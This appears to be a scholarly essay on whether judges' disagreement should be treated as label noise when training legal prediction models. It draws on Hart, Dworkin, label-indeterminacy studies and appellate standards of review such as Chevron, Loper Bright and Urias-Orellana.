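Xu and Plank recommend choosing annotators as a survey researcher would, by defining the target population, setting quotas and weighting the answers. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 system described in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), predicts individual annotators' votes and lets the user choose the jury. A developer could similarly give fired judges their former weight. But in the two-judge court, she could get any answer between 10 and 90 percent by changing the weights, and no legal rule determines which past or present judges she should include. The current bench is the right population for predicting next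 month's decisions, but no population is obviously right for learning what the standard means.

This problem exists even when the judges on a court stay the same. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that when the European Court finds a violation, the judge from the accused country dissents more often than the other judges. Some of the single dissents in their data may reflect the judge's tie to that country.

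Dissents also have no legal force. A two-to-one decision binds the parties as fully as a unanimous one, and if it sets a precedent, the dissenter has to follow it in later cases. A soft label of 0.67 would then understate the chance that an identical case comes out the same way. The vote share is more useful for cases that the precedent doesn't clearly cover, where the earlier disagreement may reappear. A close vote may also be a sign that the precedent is vulnerable, as the five-to-four decision in *Bowers* turned out to be. But Xu and colleagues note that courts often don't take up dissents, and that legal scholars disagree about whether a dissent signals a divided court.

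### A 30 percent chance of a grant

A prediction of 30 percent helps the man's lawyer, who can tell him that he will probably lose and should look for more evidence. It doesn't settle how a judge should rule. If she denies every claim below 50 percent, she turns the soft label back into a hard one. If she grants three in ten such claims at random, she reproduces the court's grant rate along with its inconsistency. Two identical claims would get different results with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent.

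The 30 percent is the share of judges who would grant the claim, and the other 70 percent may be wrong. She therefore also cannot treat it as the probability that the claim is good when weighing the harm of a wrong denial against the harm of a wrong grant.

A defender can reply that the prediction should guide the court's procedure rather than its decision. A court could send claims with predictions near 50 percent to a panel, or ask the judge to answer the strongest argument on the other side. For this use, it matters why the prediction is near 50 percent. Half of the judges might favor a grant, or the training data might include too few similar claims for a reliable prediction. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty* separates these two sources of uncertainty. More expert labels would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

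### Actual and acceptable judgments

The distribution of actual judgments shows how judges would decide, not whether they could lawfully decide that way. Suppose that seven of ten judges would grant a claim and three would deny it. If the three overlooked a statute that requires a grant, only a grant is acceptable. If they knew the law and thought two phone calls too little to justify the man's fear, a denial may be acceptable too. The soft label is 0.7 in both cases, but the set of outcomes that a competent judge could lawfully reach (the acceptable range) differs. This range can also include outcomes that none of the judges would choose, since all ten might grant a claim that the law would have let them deny.

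VariErr, a data set that Leonardelli and colleagues used in their competition, shows how researchers might collect evidence of acceptability. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. They then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, so an annotator could accept a label she had not chosen or later reject her own. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) addresses the same problem with a statistical model of labeling that distinguishes differences of interpretation from other sources of variation.

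A developer who had the judges' reasons could do something similar. If a review of the ten votes found one of the three denials invalid, seven of the remaining nine judges would favor a grant, and the soft label would rise from 0.70 to 0.78. But a denial isn't less lawful because only two judges favor it. To teach a model what the law permits, the developer would need to label each outcome separately as acceptable or not.

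These labels depend on the reviewers. Xu and Plank say explanations help distinguish error from legitimate variation but don't fully solve the problem. Judges who share a mistaken belief about converts would probably accept each other's reasons for denying converts' claims.

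## Disagreement as evidence that the standard leaves the outcome open

If the law permits both a grant and a denial for the man with the leaflets, neither judge made a mistake. The label "granted" is then correct but incomplete, because it omits the other lawful outcome. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such cases exist and, if so, how common they are.

### Hart's core and penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the rule. He wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled" and that someone has to take responsibility for classifying them.

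Hart thought judges could decide penumbral cases rationally, in light of social aims. But he declined to count those aims as part of the law, partly because doing so would suggest that every legal question is as open as the ones in the penumbra. On his view, two judges can therefore reach opposite results in a penumbral case without either misapplying the rule. Under the "well-founded fear" standard, an applicant with a prison record and torture scars is in the core, and one who has received two threatening phone calls is probably in the penumbra.

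The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that language alone could mark out the core. Schauer (2008) discusses Fuller's example of a truck in working order that serves as a memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without knowing the rule's purpose. If he was right, a developer can't identify the clear cases from the rule's wording alone.

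### Realist and critical claims

Some American legal realists of the 1930s made a more radical claim. Hart quotes Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1930 that what officials do about disputes is "the law itself". If this were literally true, every decision would be correct, including two opposite decisions on identical facts, and the only label noise would be clerical errors. Llewellyn later called these words "unhappy" and at best a very partial statement of the truth, since law also serves to control officials. Hart thought that without a settled core, it would make no sense to speak of rules controlling what courts decide.

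Steging and Zbiegień also mention critical legal studies, a later movement whose scholars treat law as a political practice and its outcomes as products of existing power. The large gap between the parties' appointees in affirmative action cases fits this claim better than the small gap in criminal appeals does.

One reply is that people rarely disagree about what the law dictates in particular cases. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, quotes the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's observation that agreement on this is "massive and pervasive." This is a good answer to the claim that law in general is indeterminate, but it is less useful to a developer, whose training data come from litigated cases, where close questions are probably overrepresented.

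### Dworkin's right-answer thesis

Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. The community is deeply divided over whether that makes the contract sacrilegious. Dworkin (1978) argued in *No Right Answer?* that there may still be a right answer to whether Tom can enforce the contract.

Lawyers treat every contract as either valid, so that a judge must enforce it, or not valid, so that she must refuse. Dworkin considered two objections to this. The first is that there is a third category between valid and invalid, as middle age lies between youth and old age. He answered that lawyers don't use such a category. The second is that some contracts are borderline, so that neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true of them.

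Dworkin accepted that the law sometimes gives judges a choice. If a statute sets a sentence of three to five years, the judge has no duty to impose either the maximum the prosecution wants or the minimum the defense wants. So even on his account, much of the disagreement in the sentencing experiments need not involve error. Whether a fear is well founded, by contrast, looks more like whether a contract is valid.

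Dworkin also denied that vague words guarantee open outcomes, because the law may contain a rule for dealing with vagueness. A court might hold that a vague statute changes the law only where its words clearly apply. If it isn't clear that Sunday contracts are sacrilegious, the court would then enforce Tom's. An asylum system could likewise require judges to deny a claim whenever the fear is not clearly well founded. Judges would still disagree about which fears are clear, but Dworkin thought his opponents had to show that such disputes have no answer, not merely that the answer is hard to find.

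### No answer and an unknowable answer

Richard III either murdered the princes in the Tower or didn't, even if nobody ever learns which. Dworkin contrasted such questions with whether Dickens's character David Copperfield had type A blood. Dickens never mentioned David's blood type, and nothing in the novel makes one type more likely than another, so there is no fact to discover.

Many questions about David Copperfield have no answer if readers may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied, but most of the interesting ones do if readers may assert whatever best explains the story. Dworkin thought that law resembles the second kind of discussion. On his theory, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite. That justification has to fit the settled law and be sound as political morality. He expected ties in fit to be "so rare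 as to be exotic" in a developed legal system, and political morality could decide between theories that did tie.

A developer who labels the leaflets case "grant or denial" could mean that the law requires one of those outcomes and she doesn't know which, or that the law leaves the outcome open. The label is a complete description of the law only in the second situation, because in the first, one of the two outcomes is wrong. The judges' votes could be the same in both situations.

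Dworkin assumed rather than proved that ties in fit are rare, and he conceded that he hadn't ruled out a successful philosophical argument against his view. *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* (Guest, 2016) defends him but acknowledges that his theory depends on there being right answers to most evaluative questions. *Judicial Cybernetics* (Farago, 1980) rejects as untenable the claim that one side has a right to win in virtually every civil case. A developer who uses Dworkin to justify treating disagreement as noise therefore relies on disputed views about both morality and law.

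### The argument from persistent disagreement

People often cite judges' disagreement as evidence that the law leaves the outcome open. That conclusion follows from two premises, but both are doubtful. The first is that competent judges who know all the relevant facts still disagree after hearing the arguments. The second is that they would agree if the law settled the matter.

Court data rarely establish the first premise, because judges may disagree about the facts. Suppose ten judges each hear the man with the leaflets. Five grant his claim, three deny it because they don't believe the phone calls happened, and two believe him but deny it because they think two calls aren't enough. The outcomes split five to five, but only the seven judges who believed him considered whether two calls are enough, and they split five to two. The other three denials aren't evidence of whether the standard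 is open. Inattention can also divide judges, as Norris's finding about workload suggests. The sentencing experiments avoided disputes over credibility by giving every judge the same file, but those judges heard no lawyers.

Dworkin attacked the second premise. He traced it to what he called the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim can't be true if reasonable people who knew all the physical and psychological facts could still reject it. He replied that there may be other kinds of fact. Readers of *David Copperfield* can argue about which account of David's behavior makes better sense of the novel, rank the arguments and recognize good ones on the other side. A skeptic who joins the discussion will soon find some accounts more convincing than others. This reply shows that a disputed question can have a right answer, but it doesn't show that any particular disputed question has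 one.

Judges may also disagree because they are unsure how cases should be decided. Cox describes a judge who knows the facts, the law and the competing theories of adjudication but doubts which theory is correct. Cox argues that she should sometimes act on a theory she thinks is less likely to be right, if a mistake would be much more serious under that theory. For example, she might have 60 percent confidence in a theory that requires a denial and 40 percent in one that requires a grant. If a wrongful grant is a loss of 1 under the first theory and a wrongful denial is a loss of 10 under the second, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for a grant and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for a denial. She grants the claim although she thinks a denial is more likely to be correct, so her label doesn't record her best guess about the law. Cox warns that comparing losses across theories is very difficult because they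 share no common scale.

Agreement among judges doesn't prove that the law settles a case either, because it may come from a shared habit. For example, all the judges on a court might deny claims from people who never went to the police, even though no statute or precedent requires a police report.

Disagreement can still be evidence that the standard leaves a case open, even though it isn't proof. Suppose that 20 percent of a court's cases are open, and that two judges would split on half of the open cases and 10 percent of the settled ones. Open cases then account for 10 of every 18 splits, or 56 percent. If the judges split on only 2 percent of the settled cases, open cases account for 86 percent of splits. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how often judges disagree about settled cases, which nobody can measure without first knowing which cases are settled. Fischman's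 indeterminacy-error curve leaves the share of open cases unspecified for the same reason.

### Label indeterminacy in machine learning

In machine learning, "label indeterminacy" has a different meaning. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduced the term for labels that nobody can know and that developers can fill in only through arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. Its example is the recovery of comatose patients after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. This was true of 1,650 of the study's 2,676 patients.

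Schoeffer and colleagues trained models using ten ways to handle these patients. One left them out, another assumed that the doctors had always been right to withdraw treatment, and others used estimates from a panel of 38 experts. On patients with known outcomes, all ten models were almost equally good at ranking those who recovered above those who didn't, with scores from 0.921 to 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions for the other patients differed greatly, which testing on known outcomes would not have revealed. The model that assumed the doctors were right gave 52 percent of these patients at most a 1 percent chance of recovery, while the model that used the most optimistic expert's estimate gave 0.6 percent of them a chance that low.

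In their October 2025 study of the European Court of Human Rights, Steging and Zbiegień applied the idea to cases that only a Chamber had heard. Besides the four schemes already described, they tried five others:

- recording no violation if even one judge voted against a violation
- treating the seven votes as seven training examples, each with a weight of one seventh
- leaving out the Chamber cases
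- leaving them out but giving more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them
- giving each Chamber case the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case

The reweighted scheme had the highest average score on the Grand Chamber test, 0.23, where 0 is chance. But it assumes that every case could reach the Grand Chamber, which Steging and Zbiegień say is untrue. Small differences between schemes may also mean little. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that using each expert's label separately often produces the same model as using the average. These two schemes scored −0.06 and 0.02 on the Strasbourg data, so a gap of that size is probably not meaningful.

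### The bail experiment

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant will come back for trial. Guards bring jailed defendants to court, so these defendants almost always appear, and their records don't show whether they would have come back if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five ways to label such cases, using 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania between 2016 and 2020.

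An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A court releases 70 defendants and detains 30. Twenty of the released defendants resemble the detained ones, and 4 of those 20 fail to appear. Of the other 50 released defendants, 3 fail to appear.

| Treatment of the 30 detained defendants | Failure rate in the training data (%) |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | 7 |
| Label them all "failed to appear" | 37 |
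| Leave them out | 10 |
| Leave them out and give similar released defendants more weight | 13 |
| Copy labels from similar released defendants | 13 |

The first scheme treats an appearance under guard as voluntary. The second assumes the judge was right about every defendant she detained. A model trained on it will therefore recommend detaining similar people, and their detention will produce more labels of the same kind. Steging and Zbiegień consider both schemes questionable for prediction but suggest using them as lower and upper bounds. In the example, the failure rate if the court had released everyone must lie between 7 and 37 percent. The last two schemes assume the records contain everything that matters about the defendants, although judges usually see much more than the data set includes.

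Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each labeling scheme. On cases with known outcomes, all 15 combinations scored about 0.10 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But changing the labeling scheme altered the predictions more than changing the type of model did. Reweighting made almost no difference compared with leaving the detained defendants out.

They also raise a legal objection to filling in the labels. If a developer labels a defendant as likely to abscond, the defendant can't challenge the label, because he can't show what he would have done if the judge had released him.

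### How the two kinds of indeterminacy differ

In both legal experiments, the missing fact is what would have happened under a different procedure, if the Grand Chamber had heard the case or the judge had released the defendant. Whether a defendant comes back for trial isn't a question of law.

Either kind of indeterminacy can occur without the other. Even if every human-rights case had one right answer, a developer wouldn't know what the Grand Chamber would have decided in most of them. Hearing every case would make all the Grand Chamber's decisions known, but some might still be choices between two lawful outcomes. The two kinds also need different remedies, since sending a random sample of Chamber cases to the Grand Chamber would show how often the two bodies disagree but not whether the law required either result.

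Schoeffer and colleagues describe the unknowable label as a feature of the world rather than a gap in our knowledge. However, many of their cases look more like Dworkin's example of Richard III than his example of David Copperfield, because a patient may have had a definite capacity to recover that nobody can now observe. An open legal case has no such hidden outcome.

### Sets of outcomes

If a case is open, its most accurate label is the set of outcomes that the law permits. A settled asylum claim would have the label {grant} or {denial}, and an open one {grant, denial}. One way to train on a set $S$ is to penalize the model only for the probability it puts outside the set:

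$$L=-\log\sum_{k\in S}q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the predicted probability of outcome $k$. With only two possible outcomes, the probabilities in an open case always add up to 1, so the loss is zero whatever the model predicts. The label then has the same effect as dropping the case.

Labels that list every outcome the law allows are more informative when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the law rules out a denial but allows either asylum or a lesser form of protection. If the model gives the two allowed outcomes a combined probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If that probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11, however the model divides the 0.9 between them. Training therefore lowers the probability of a denial without favoring either of the other two outcomes.

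To teach a model to recognize open cases, the developer can instead ask separately whether a grant would be lawful and whether a denial would be. In an open case, the answer to both is "yes", and a model can predict each "yes" with a probability of 0.9. A soft label can't express this because its probabilities for a grant and a denial must add up to 1.

Someone still has to decide which cases the legal standard leaves open. A developer who treats every case that divides judges as open will label some judges' errors as lawful outcomes. Lawyers could review the judges' reasons, but they might disagree too. The rules on when an appeal court must accept a decision it would not have made itself offer some independent evidence of which cases are open.

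### Abstention and exclusion

A model could decline to choose an outcome in open cases. Developers usually have a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. If an error is ten times as bad as sending the case to a person, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds 10 percent. This calculation gives no reason to abstain in an open case, because neither outcome is legally wrong. A better reason is Hart's point that someone has to take responsibility for the choice, and a judge has the authority to do so. The model should therefore report whether it abstained because it lacked information, which more evidence might fix, or because the law permits both outcomes and someone has to decide.

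Excluding open cases from training is simpler but doesn't stop the model from meeting similar cases later. Suppose that applicants with no threats lose, applicants with ten threats win, and the developer drops every case in between. The model must still draw a line somewhere between zero and ten, and without labels in that range, the line's position depends on the model's design and the other facts in the files. The model may then give a confident answer for the man with two phone calls, although the developer dropped such cases because they had no single answer.

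### The duty to decide

A judge has to grant or deny the claim of the man with the leaflets, even if the law leaves his case open. A model that makes first decisions for a benefits office would also have to choose. The need to decide is a serious objection to using abstention everywhere, but it doesn't prove that every case has a right answer. Dworkin himself noted that if the law provides no answer, the judge "must do what he can on his own".

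A developer can answer the objection by having the model first predict which outcomes are lawful and then, if there is more than one, apply a rule for choosing between them. The rule might favor the applicant because a wrongful denial could lead to his death, or favor denial because he has the burden of proof. The model can't learn this rule from training labels that record only what is lawful. It could learn one from labels that record what judges chose, but that rule would reflect the particular judges who decided the cases.

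A fixed rule would treat identical open claims alike, which different judges often fail to do. It would also remove the discretion that made the claims open. If 60 percent of judges would have granted claims based on two phone calls, a rule that denies every open claim would turn all those grants into denials. Each denial would be lawful on its own, but the developer would have made a choice for the whole country that the law had left to individual judges.

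## Deference doctrines and the range of acceptable answers

The standard of review determines how far an appeal court must defer to the decision under appeal. "Affirmed" can therefore mean that the appeal judges agree with the result, or only that they did not find it unreasonable.

### Standards of review in the United States

Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review. If a trial judge thinks a statute gives people one year to file a claim and the appeal judges think it gives them two, they reverse her, however careful her reasoning was.

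Appellate courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they find clear error. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court held that an error is clear when the reviewing court has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) added that if the evidence permits two views, a judge who adopts either of them has not clearly erred.

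Courts usually review findings by government agencies for substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough to support the finding. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court described this test as slightly more deferential than clear error, but it could find no earlier case in which a court had admitted that using one test instead of the other would have changed the result.

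Trial judges also make many choices that no precise rule governs, such as whether to excuse a missed deadline. Appeal courts reverse these only for abuse of discretion. In *Doe v. Kelly* (2017), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, the Ninth Circuit explained that under this standard, when a trial judge has identified the correct legal rule, it reverses only if her application of the rule was illogical, implausible or without support in the record.

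The most deferential test applies when a prisoner uses habeas corpus to challenge a state conviction in federal court. Under *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the federal court must leave the state court's decision in place as long as fair-minded jurists could disagree about whether it was correct. This deference can come on top of the state court's own deference to the trial judge. In *Renico v. Lett* (2010), a trial judge had declared a mistrial, and the state's highest court found no abuse of discretion. The Supreme Court asked only whether that finding was reasonable, not whether the trial judge had been right.

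| Standard of review | The reviewing court reverses if | Meaning of "affirmed" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | It would have decided differently | The court agrees with the result |
| Clear error | It is firmly convinced of a mistake | The court may have doubts |
| Substantial evidence | No reasonable person could have made the finding | A reasonable person could have made it |
| Abuse of discretion | The judge made a legal error or an unreasonable choice | The choice was open to her |
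| Habeas | No fair-minded jurist could think the decision correct | Some fair-minded jurist could |

The order is approximate, because courts word these tests differently and apply them more strictly to some rulings than to others. Even under fresh review, an appeal court that affirms doesn't always agree with the trial judge. It may affirm for reasons she never gave, or because her mistake made no difference to the result.

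### Opposite rulings that both survive

Suppose two lawyers each file an appeal two weeks late because an assistant misread the rules. A federal judge may excuse a late filing caused by "excusable neglect". She has to weigh the length of the delay, the reason for it, the harm to the other side and the lawyer's good faith, but the test doesn't specify how much each factor counts. Judge A excuses the first lawyer, while Judge B refuses to excuse the second on nearly identical facts. An appeal court finds no abuse of discretion in either ruling and affirms both.

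The Ninth Circuit came close to describing this situation in *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004). A large law firm had missed a deadline because a paralegal misread the rule, and the trial judge excused it. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, but added that it would have struggled to find a reason to reverse if the judge had refused.

Let $R$ be the set of outcomes that the appeal court would accept on these facts. Affirming Judge A's decision to excuse the lawyer shows that $R$ contains "excuse", but not whether it also contains "refuse". Affirming Judge B's refusal shows only that $R$ contains "refuse". Together, the two rulings establish that $R$ is {excuse, refuse}, but only if the cases are alike. A developer who reads "affirmed" as "correct" would wrongly conclude that the law required Judge A to excuse the lawyer and Judge B to refuse.

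Suppose a model predicts separately whether each outcome would be acceptable. Judge A's affirmed ruling supplies a "yes" for excusing the delay, but it doesn't show whether refusing would also have been acceptable, so the developer should leave the label for refusing blank rather than enter "no".

When two trial judges give opposite answers to the same legal question, an appeal court that decides the question afresh in both cases can't approve both. In *Hamm v. Ameriquest Mortgage*, for example, two borrowers brought legally identical suits against a lender over its disclosure forms, and two trial judges reached opposite results. Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, described a similar pair of cases in 1996. The second judge in that pair disagreed so strongly with the first that he punished the plaintiff for relying on the first judge's opinion.

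Some lawyers object to letting opposite rulings stand. *On Reconsideration. Warning*, an article published by the American Bar Association, objects that the result then depends on chance. A worksheet from the Tennessee Courts warns that deference should not produce "seemingly irreconcilable precedents". Both sources question whether such rulings are fair or consistent, but accept that they occur.

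### Affirmance rates and reversals

A high affirmance rate may reflect a lenient standard of review rather than accurate trial judges. In a hypothetical court, 100 lawyers ask to be excused for filing late. In 40 cases, 95 percent of judges would excuse the lawyer, in another 40, 95 percent would refuse, and in the last 20, judges are evenly divided. A randomly chosen judge decides each case, and the losing side always appeals. About four rulings go against a 95 percent consensus. If the appeal court reverses only those, it affirms about 96 of the 100. If it decided every case afresh and thought refusal was right in all 20 close cases, it would also reverse the ten or so close rulings that excused the lawyer, and would affirm only about 86.

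Of the 96 rulings that survive deferential review, 20 (21 percent) come from the close cases, where the appeal court would also have affirmed the opposite ruling. But people are less likely to appeal when they have little chance of winning. If only a quarter of the losers in the 76 clear and typical cases appealed, and everyone else still appealed, 20 of 39 affirmances, or about half, would come from close cases.

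Actual affirmance rates can be even higher. *Abuse of Discretion* (2018), an article by the law firm Morrison Mahoney, counted about 34 cases or issues that Massachusetts appeal courts reviewed for abuse of discretion in part of February 2018, with one reversal. The sample is tiny and doesn't show that the trial judges were right in all the other cases.

A reversal is stronger evidence if the appeal court rejected the outcome itself. If it holds that no reasonable judge could have refused to excuse a lawyer, then excusing the lawyer was the only acceptable outcome. The range of acceptable outcomes still depends on which judges define it. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court justices agreed that a lenient sentence should be reviewed for abuse of discretion, but disagreed about which of the trial judge's reasons for leniency were abuses.

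Many reversals concern the trial court's reasoning rather than the outcome. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Arguing "abuse of discretion"*, trial courts rarely make irrational rulings, but they do misstate the law or make findings without enough evidence. An appeals court may then send the case back, and the judge may lawfully reach the same outcome under the correct rule. The developer should label that reversal as a legal error and leave the outcome unlabeled.

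### Three affirmances of one asylum denial

The meaning of "affirmed" can change greatly within one case, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana, who had fled El Salvador with his wife and child, testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. Men had threatened him after each of several moves, and one had assaulted him.

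The immigration judge believed Urias-Orellana but found no persecution. Under the First Circuit's precedents, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm, and the judge saw no medical or psychological evidence of that. The judge also found no well-founded fear of future persecution, because the danger had returned only when Urias-Orellana went back to his hometown or the surrounding area.

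The Board of Immigration Appeals affirmed. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the family's lawyer said that the Board decides afresh whether undisputed facts amount to persecution. If so, its affirmance meant that it agreed with the judge. The First Circuit affirmed because the evidence did not compel the opposite conclusion. On March 4, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed because the First Circuit had used the right standard of review. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the family had suffered persecution. A developer would therefore be wrong to count either court's affirmance as another vote against the claim.

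The Court held that federal appeals courts must use the substantial-evidence test for the whole persecution finding, including the application of the legal definition to undisputed facts. The finding stands unless "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". The parties agreed that courts still decide the legal definition afresh.

If an immigration judge denies the claim of the man with the leaflets because two phone calls are too little, a federal court will therefore usually have to uphold the denial. That doesn't mean a grant would have been wrong. Federal courts hear these petitions only against orders of removal, so their decisions help show which denials fall within the acceptable range, but hardly ever which grants do.

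Older asylum labels are harder to interpret. Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*, counts six circuits that had reviewed persecution findings afresh and five that had used the deferential substantial-evidence test. But the Court cited decisions from all six in which judges had applied the deferential test to the whole question. A developer therefore has to check the opinion, not just the circuit, to see which test the judges applied.

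Valdez also criticizes the Court's reliance on *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), which she says concerned the persecutors' motives, not whether the harm was serious enough. The Court read that decision more broadly and reasoned that Congress had written the decision's test into the statute in 1996. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the ruling as a forerunner of three decisions near the end of the term that deferred to the executive on immigration enforcement.

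### Unreasonableness in England and the margin of appreciation

English judges use the idea of a range when they review decisions by public authorities. In *Wednesbury* (1948), the Court of Appeal rejected a cinema owner's challenge to a town's ban on children under 15 at Sunday showings. Lord Greene explained that a court could intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. In a 2018 case brought by the Law Society, the High Court said a simpler test was whether the decision fell outside the range of reasonable decisions open to the authority. It treated serious flaws in the reasoning as a separate form of unreasonableness, so an authority that loses on that ground may be able to make the same decision again for better reasons.

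In *Re W* (1971), a case about a mother who refused to let her child be adopted, Lord Hailsham said that two reasonable parents could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts. But he also said that "not every reasonable exercise of judgment is right".

The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", some freedom to decide how to apply the Convention. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it accepted the conviction of a publisher for selling a schoolbook with a frank chapter on sex, although the book circulated freely in other European countries. The Court reasoned that national authorities were better placed to judge what protecting morals required in their own country. A state could therefore comply with the Convention whether it allowed or banned the book.

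The European Court of Human Rights gives states a wide margin of appreciation on moral questions where European countries differ, a narrower one where they largely agree, and none on torture. "No violation" can therefore mean that a state did nothing wrong, or that its choice was one of several the Convention allows. The Strasbourg data sets give both the same label.

The margin can also shrink. In 1998, the Court narrowly held that the United Kingdom could refuse to recognize transgender people's gender in law. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), it unanimously held that this refusal no longer fell within the margin. The labels therefore need dates, because refusal was an acceptable outcome under the Court's case law in 1998 but not in 2002.

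### From *Chevron* to a single best reading

For 40 years, U.S. courts also deferred to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. *Chevron* (1984) concerned whether the Environmental Protection Agency could treat a whole industrial plant as one "stationary source" of pollution. The Supreme Court held that if a statute was silent or ambiguous on a question, courts had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if they would have read it differently. An agency could later adopt a different reading and win again. Two rulings could therefore uphold opposite readings without contradicting each other, as with the rulings on the late lawyers.

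The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, which courts must find for themselves, and that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible." Courts may still learn from an agency's view but can't treat it as binding. On this account, if two courts uphold opposite readings of the same statute, at least one of them is wrong, which is also the assumption behind treating judicial disagreement as label noise.

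The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) calls the existence of a single best reading the decision's most important premise. The Court supported this premise by noting that courts always settle on one reading when no agency is involved. But like the duty to decide a case, the need to choose a reading doesn't prove that there is one right answer.

The Court also left earlier rulings in force. A precedent that upheld an agency's reading as permissible still binds lower courts, even if no court has decided whether that reading was the best one. Developers who want labels for the best reading can't assume that such precedents provide them.

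*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more room when they apply standards. The Court accepted that Congress often gives agencies a choice by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute may be that the agency has discretion, and then a court checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

Federal law requires a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects of certain projects. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges decide what "detailed" means, while the agency largely decides how much detail a particular report needs. It told courts to accept those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

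The report in that case ran to more than 3,600 pages and covered an 88-mile railroad in Utah. An appeals court had rejected it for not fully analyzing the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the appeals court should have deferred and that the law did not require a study of those separate projects. The board that wrote the report had examined some of their effects anyway, and the Court did not object. So a shorter report and a longer one could both have been lawful.

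Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the standard of review, modified it or created a new one. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Glicksman sees a clash between the Court's hostility to agency power and its habit of interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act narrowly. *Seven County* and *Loper Bright* are compatible if courts can separate a word's meaning from its application, which is hard to do. Whether two threatening phone calls amount to persecution seems to depend as much on what "persecution" means as on the facts about the man who received them. In *Urias-Orellana*, the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the problem by holding that *Loper Bright* doesn't apply where a statute itself requires deference.

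### Reasons for deference

If courts deferred only where the law allows several answers, the standard of review would show which cases are open. But a court may also defer to a decision that it thinks is probably wrong. The legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg distinguished two kinds of discretion. With primary discretion, no outside criterion exists by which anyone could call the choice wrong. With secondary discretion, the choice can be wrong, but nobody has the authority to overturn it. His example of secondary discretion was a college football game in 1940 in which an official mistakenly gave Cornell an extra play. Cornell scored on it, and the officials' error was plain, but the rules gave nobody the power to change the result. (Cornell gave up the win voluntarily.)

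The table sorts the doctrines by the main reasons that courts have given for them.

| Doctrine | Main reasons given | Do they imply several right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear error | The trial judge saw the witnesses; repeating her work costs too much | No |
| Substantial evidence in asylum cases | Congress required deference; the finding depends heavily on facts | No |
| Abuse of discretion | The trial judge knows the case; some questions have no uniquely right answer | Sometimes |
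| Habeas | States have the main responsibility for their criminal cases | No |
| English unreasonableness | Parliament gave the decision to the authority | Sometimes |
| Margin of appreciation | National authorities know local conditions and have democratic legitimacy | Sometimes |
| *Chevron* | Agencies have expertise, make policy and answer to the President | Yes, for unclear statutes |
| *Seven County* | The agency has discretion and knows the facts; close review delays projects | Yes, within limits |

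The question of whether the man with the leaflets received two threatening phone calls has one right answer, no matter how much an appeal court defers to the judge who heard him testify. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court extended this deference to findings based only on documents. Appeal judges can read documents just as well, so the trial judge's better view of the witnesses can't explain that part of the rule. The Court also relied on the trial judge's experience in finding facts and on the effort needed to do the work twice.

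Some courts say that a question has no single answer. In *G v G* (1985), an English custody case, Lord Fraser wrote that most such cases have no right answer, and that a judge can only look for a reasonably satisfactory one. Australia's High Court took a similar view of the "just and equitable" division of a couple's property in *Norbis v Norbis* (1986). A developer has good reason to treat affirmed rulings in these areas as evidence of an acceptable range of answers. An affirmance on habeas is much weaker evidence, because the federal court may believe that the state court got the law wrong and still affirm.

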